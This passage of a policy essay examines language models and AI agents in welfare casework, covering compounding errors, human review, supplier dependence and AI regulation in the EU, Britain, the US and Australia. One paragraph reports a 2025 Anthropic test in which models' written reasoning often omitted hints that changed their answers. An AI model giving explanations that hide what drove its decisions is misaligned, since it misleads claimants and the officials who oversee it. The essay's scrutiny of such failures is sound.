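Agents have less of a public record in casework. An agent checking child benefit might compare travel records, write to the parent, wait for a reply and then stop the payment. If each of 20 steps is right 99 percent of the time, only about 82 percent of cases go through without an error. Some errors wouldn't matter, and the agent might correct others, but it can also act on one before any official has read the file. Richard Nevinson of the British data protection regulator said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes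 from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

### How the errors differ

Robodebt's income averaging made the same legal mistake every time, so a single test case, Amato's, undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. A learned model's errors vary from person to person, so a claimant who proves that a model misread her medical report has not shown that it misread anyone else's.

To challenge the model itself, her lawyers would need statistics. If it wrongly refused 6 percent of migrants and 3 percent of everyone else, they would need about 750 correctly rechecked cases from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A legal aid office with 20 clients couldn't collect that many, though an auditor could. The lawyers could still argue that the agency had no legal basis for using the model, or that the agency's secrecy made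 the system impossible to contest, as the SyRI claimants did in the Netherlands.

The reasons in a decision letter are also harder to trust. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic added hints to exam questions to test whether models' written reasoning disclosed what influenced their answers. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it only about 25 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models are now old, but the test shows that a clear, plausible explanation can leave out what determined the decision.

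A claimant might be told in an AI-drafted letter that she was refused because of a missing payslip, when the result really depended on her address. She would send the payslip and be refused again. EFA, an Australian digital rights group, notes that an official whose decision is challenged in court must be able to say which facts counted and which didn't, but an official who signed a model's draft may not know. Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses this problem in administrative decisions that use generative AI.

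A language model can give different answers to the same file, which affects testing. A borderline claimant might be refused in three runs out of ten. An agency can run each file several times and send the cases where the answers differ to an official, but this wouldn't reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

Australia's automatic benefit cancellations went wrong because nobody updated the system after a legal change. With a rented language model, the software may also change when the law hasn't. The supplier may replace the version the agency tested, and the agency can then learn little about the new version from the old results.

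Few companies make the strongest models, so several agencies may depend on the same one. If one agency wrongly refuses someone, the next could then make the same mistake. If the auditor's software also uses that model, it may miss the error too. The Dutch courts, tax office and parliament had a similar weakness when each relied on another's judgment.

### Do officials catch the mistakes?

Governments usually promise that an official will check what the AI produces. There seems to be no good public test of caseworkers reviewing a language model's drafts in their ordinary work, so the evidence comes from similar situations.

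The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from AI. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had made fair. The participants followed both equally often, so their oversight didn't filter out the discrimination.

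The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got a more encouraging result in the Netherlands in three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The 904 participants in the second experiment followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. This didn't happen among the civil servants, whom the researchers tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal.

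These results suggest that people don't have a special faith in computers. They may defer to software about as much as to a colleague, but unlike a colleague, software can advise on every file in the country.

Experts are much less accurate when the advice they receive is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 80 to 20 percent.

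A smaller figure also appears in debates about the civil service. The blog hey.paris cites a finding that wrong automated advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. That number comes from a 2012 review of medical software. At that rate, doctors who made 20 wrong decisions in 100 without the software would make about 25 after bad advice.

Even a careful reviewer can make a good system worse. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. The table uses a hypothetical reviewer who catches 45 percent of errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of correct decisions.

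| Software's error rate | Error rate after review |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 12.6% |
| 5% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 2.5% |

Human review helps a lot when the software is bad, but with the best system in the table it more than doubles the errors. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would make that system's results worse if they also wrongly overturned 2 percent of its correct decisions. Officials could instead review only decisions that go against the person. A reviewer's mistake would then usually cost the government some money, and wouldn't take away anyone's income.

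An agency can measure *c* directly. Airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A benefits office could put wrong drafts into its reviewers' queue, remove them before they reach claimants, and publish the share that the reviewers caught. That figure would be far more informative than the share of drafts that officials change, which could be low because the software is excellent or because the staff are inattentive.

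Reviewers also need permission to disagree. Since November 2025, Australian assessors have had to enter data about older people into a tool that assigns them a level of care funding. The assessors couldn't override the tool, even when it gave less support to someone whose health had got worse. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. People gathered the facts and the software, which isn't a language model, made the judgment, which is the reverse of what most oversight rules assume. Engin and colleagues argue more generally that formally including a human doesn't make a decision accountable.

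### What each explanation would require

If legal limits prevented disasters, a statute should permit each use before it starts. But many permission rules apply only when a machine decides alone, and language models mostly write drafts for officials to sign. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from Australia's legislative drafters, counts summaries and recommendations as automated decision making but calls for express legal authority only where the system itself makes the decision. Under that advice, Nevada's arrangement would need no new permission.

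A better legal test would look at what officials do in practice. If reviewers approve nearly every draft and miss most of the errors planted to test them, the law should treat the software as the decision-maker. The EU's top court reasoned similarly about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. Lawmakers could also let software grant a benefit but forbid it to refuse one, reclaim money or allege fraud. An official can see at once whether a system breaks that rule, while it may take an expert to say whether the software counts as AI.

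If outside scrutiny made the difference, an independent body needs the power to examine a system and halt it. Waiting for complaints will probably work less well than before. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Very few Robodebt recipients appealed, and a chatbot could have helped them write a letter, but more complaints also mean longer waits. A watchdog could sort complaints by the system that produced each decision to find patterns that no single tribunal member can see.

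An order to halt an automated system is useless if nobody can do the work by hand, as some American states found with their care algorithms. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with AI agents should keep enough trained staff, or a simpler system, to continue the work if the agents are shut off.

If political pressure made the difference, governments shouldn't count on savings before they have tested the system. Medicare's trial doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a company earns 15 percent of the spending it prevents and stops US$10 million of treatment, a fifth of it wrongly. It earns US$1.5 million, including US$300,000 from mistakes, unless patients appeal or the quality adjustment accounts for them. The government could instead pay a fixed fee, or pay only for refusals that survive an independent check. Australia's May 2026 budget planned to use AI in approving medicines and projects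 that affect the environment, and ABC (2026) reported a savings target of more than A$10 billion. It isn't clear how much of that would come from agencies' own budgets.

If contracts and skill explain why some governments avoided disasters, an agency needs more from a language model's supplier than the Post Office got from Fujitsu. It needs notice before an update, logs of every prompt and answer, and access to the old version so that it can rerun a disputed case. An agency gets much less under terms of use. Most suppliers of public tools such as ChatGPT exclude liability for what the tools produce, according to Mondaq's *Use of generative AI in government*, though an agency that buys directly has more room to negotiate.

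Testing takes comparatively little work. If an expert finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen files, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. At half an hour a file, that takes 150 hours, or about a month's work, and the agency can repeat the test after each update. Random files contain few rare cases, so the test also needs invented ones, such as a patient with both diabetes and cerebral palsy. Arkansas's home care software would have failed a test that included either condition.

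If governments differ less than they appear to, published random checks matter even more for language models than they did for income averaging, because nobody can find a language model's errors by reading a rule. Agencies should also publish the error rates by group.

Placing the burden of proof on the person, combined with weak outside scrutiny, best fitted the disasters. The burden of proof matters whatever technology an agency uses. If the agency can never treat a person's silence as grounds for a debt, and must continue payments until an official has seen evidence, then a bad inference by a language model leads to an unnecessary letter. Under these rules, the agency would collect some real debts more slowly and would probably never collect others.

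### The case for using more AI

A rule that blocks harmful software also blocks software that would have helped. Human officials make many mistakes, and some last longer than Robodebt did. In 2021 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the pensions department had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by about £1 billion in total, with some errors going back to 1985. Many were married women, widows or people over 80. Staff had to apply complicated rules by hand in old computer systems, and some pensioners died before anyone noticed the errors.

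The American food assistance programme measures its payment errors every year. In the 2024 financial year, these came to about 11 percent of spending, mostly overpayments. States can't easily fix this by hiring more staff, because benefits depend on incomes and households that keep changing. A model that reads payslips and spots missing deductions could reduce both overpayments and underpayments.

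The strongest use of more capable AI in government may be to look for people whom the state has wrongly refused. Suppose an agency made 100,000 refusals last year and 2,000 of them were wrong. Auditors who recheck 1,000 files at random would find about 20. Now suppose a model reads all the files and flags 60 percent of the wrong refusals and 5 percent of the right ones. Auditors who recheck 1,000 of the flagged files at random would find about 200 wrong refusals.

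| | Random check | Model picks the files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files for officials to recheck | 1,000 | 6,100 |
| Wrong refusals found | 20 | 1,200 |
| Cost of a mistaken flag | None | An official rereads a file |

The officials read about six times as many files and find 60 times as many errors. The same technology is much safer when used to look for underpayments, because a mistaken flag does not harm the claimant, whereas in Sweden's parental benefit checks it sent an innocent parent to a fraud investigator. Agencies still need the random sample to find out how many wrong refusals the model missed.

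Auditors can also test models in ways they could not test a caseworker. For example, they can submit the same invented claim 1,000 times under different names and count the refusals. The inspectors who doubted Sweden's fraud model had to rely on one year's records instead.

Engin and colleagues write that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve outcomes. Delay harms people, since someone who waits four months for disability support may lose their home, and an asylum applicant can spend years unable to plan their life.

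This argument is convincing for reading files, finding forgotten entitlements and approving clear claims, but weaker for refusals and debts. An agency can make up a late payment with arrears, but someone falsely accused may lose a job or a family, and the cases so far give little reason to think that agencies will correct such mistakes quickly. A government could automate the favourable decisions first and use the hours saved to give officials more time on the rest. Finland's immigration service wanted to do something like this in 2018, and its plan now looks better than many that went ahead.

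### Europe's delayed rules

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for benefits. It classes an AI system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Suppliers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and document how the system works. Agencies will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, assign trained people to oversee it, tell claimants they are using it and explain its role in a decision to claimants who ask. It is unclear whether the Act treats a model that only picks claimants for fraud checks as high-risk, and the Act would not cover Robodebt's simple software.

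None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers systems that control access to essential services. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

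Under the amended articles reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system in use before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for 33 months before the duties apply. It isn't obvious whether replacing one language model with a newer one would count as a significant change, and suppliers will have reason to say that it doesn't.

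The amendments improve some of the safeguards discussed above. A company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model must agree in writing what information and technical access it will get, and breaking this rule can lead to a fine. If a customer turns a general system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must share its documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not use the system for high-risk purposes.

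Agencies also gain permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to detect bias, but the law does not require them to check for bias. It gives eligibility and risk-scoring tools as an example of where bias can arise.

The AI Act requires agencies to keep a high-risk system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months, a minimum that is worrying after Horizon. Michigan took 22 months to stop its computer from making fraud findings, and the Robodebt claimants reached a court after three years. An agency that kept its logs for only the minimum period could lawfully have deleted the evidence before either of those points.

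### Looser rules in Britain and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on automated decisions. Britain had kept the European ban on significant decisions made by machine alone, which had few exceptions. The Act permits these decisions on most legal grounds, but keeps stricter conditions for those that use sensitive data such as health records, which disability claims nearly always involve.

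People can still find out about an automated decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to step in. These rights apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. *New U.K. data law takes full effect* (Hodge, 2026) reported on the law's completion in September.

The regulator that must interpret the Act also changed. A new Information Commission took over on 30 September 2026 with the same powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming on 13 November, according to *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from the Information Commission's Office. British agencies thus got wider permission to automate decisions before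 they had an official explanation of what counts as a meaningful human check.

In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Most benefit decisions would qualify. Agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place:

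- testing before use and an impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- trained staff who can intervene
- a way for people to appeal

An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, which is close to the power to halt a system that was missing in the earlier cases. But the agency enforces this on itself, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement. Nevada's unemployment appeals fall outside the instruction because they are a state matter.

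### Australia after Robodebt

Australia still doesn't have the legal framework that the Royal Commission recommended in July 2023. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework as one of five AI safety priorities. Meanwhile, the 2026 disability insurance law lets software make evaluative judgements, which the March 2026 drafting advice treats with special caution. That advice counts even the choice to open an investigation as a judgement, so a risk score that triggers investigations automatically would raise the same concern.

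From 10 December 2026, agencies and most larger companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use in significant decisions, and what kinds of decisions those are. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this can include AI-assisted decisions that a person ultimately makes, so the duty applies more broadly than the drafters' rule on legal authority.

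The duty is still weak. The OAIC states that it gives people no right to be notified of a particular decision or to contest one. Under it, a Robodebt recipient could have read in a privacy policy that the department used tax records to calculate debts, but would have learned nothing about averaging. Western Australia's rules, in force since 1 July 2026, are stronger because public bodies there must notify people and let them ask for human intervention.

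Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September that comes closer to the Royal Commission's recommendation. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents the bill partly as a response to the aged-care tool. The Senate had passed its own bill to let assessors override that tool, and Chaney writes that the government's eventual fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results.

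The *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* would generally bar agencies from automating discretion, require a risk assessment before they automate decisions, and set up a public register, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX (2026), a site that tracks parliament. It would also let the ombudsman review and audit systems, though the summary doesn't mention a power to order a halt. In 2017 the ombudsman's office accepted what the departments told it about Robodebt, so audits would be an improvement only if the office tested systems itself.

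The bill is unlikely to pass without government support. In late November OPAX still recorded no vote on it, and four of the five other bills listed under Chaney's name had dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

For somebody whom an AI system has wrongly refused a benefit, the rules offer very different help:

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | What the person could get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Passed, applies to benefits systems from December 2027 | Notice and an explanation |
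| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In force | A human review, if no human was meaningfully involved |
| US budget office instruction | Issued in April 2025, with a one-year deadline | An appeal, in federal programmes |
| Western Australian privacy law | In force since July 2026 | Notice and human intervention |
| Australian federal privacy duty | Passed, starts on 10 December | A general statement in a privacy policy |
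| Australian federal framework | Announced in July | Undecided |
| Chaney's bill | Before parliament | Notice, an explanation and, for high-risk systems, a human override |
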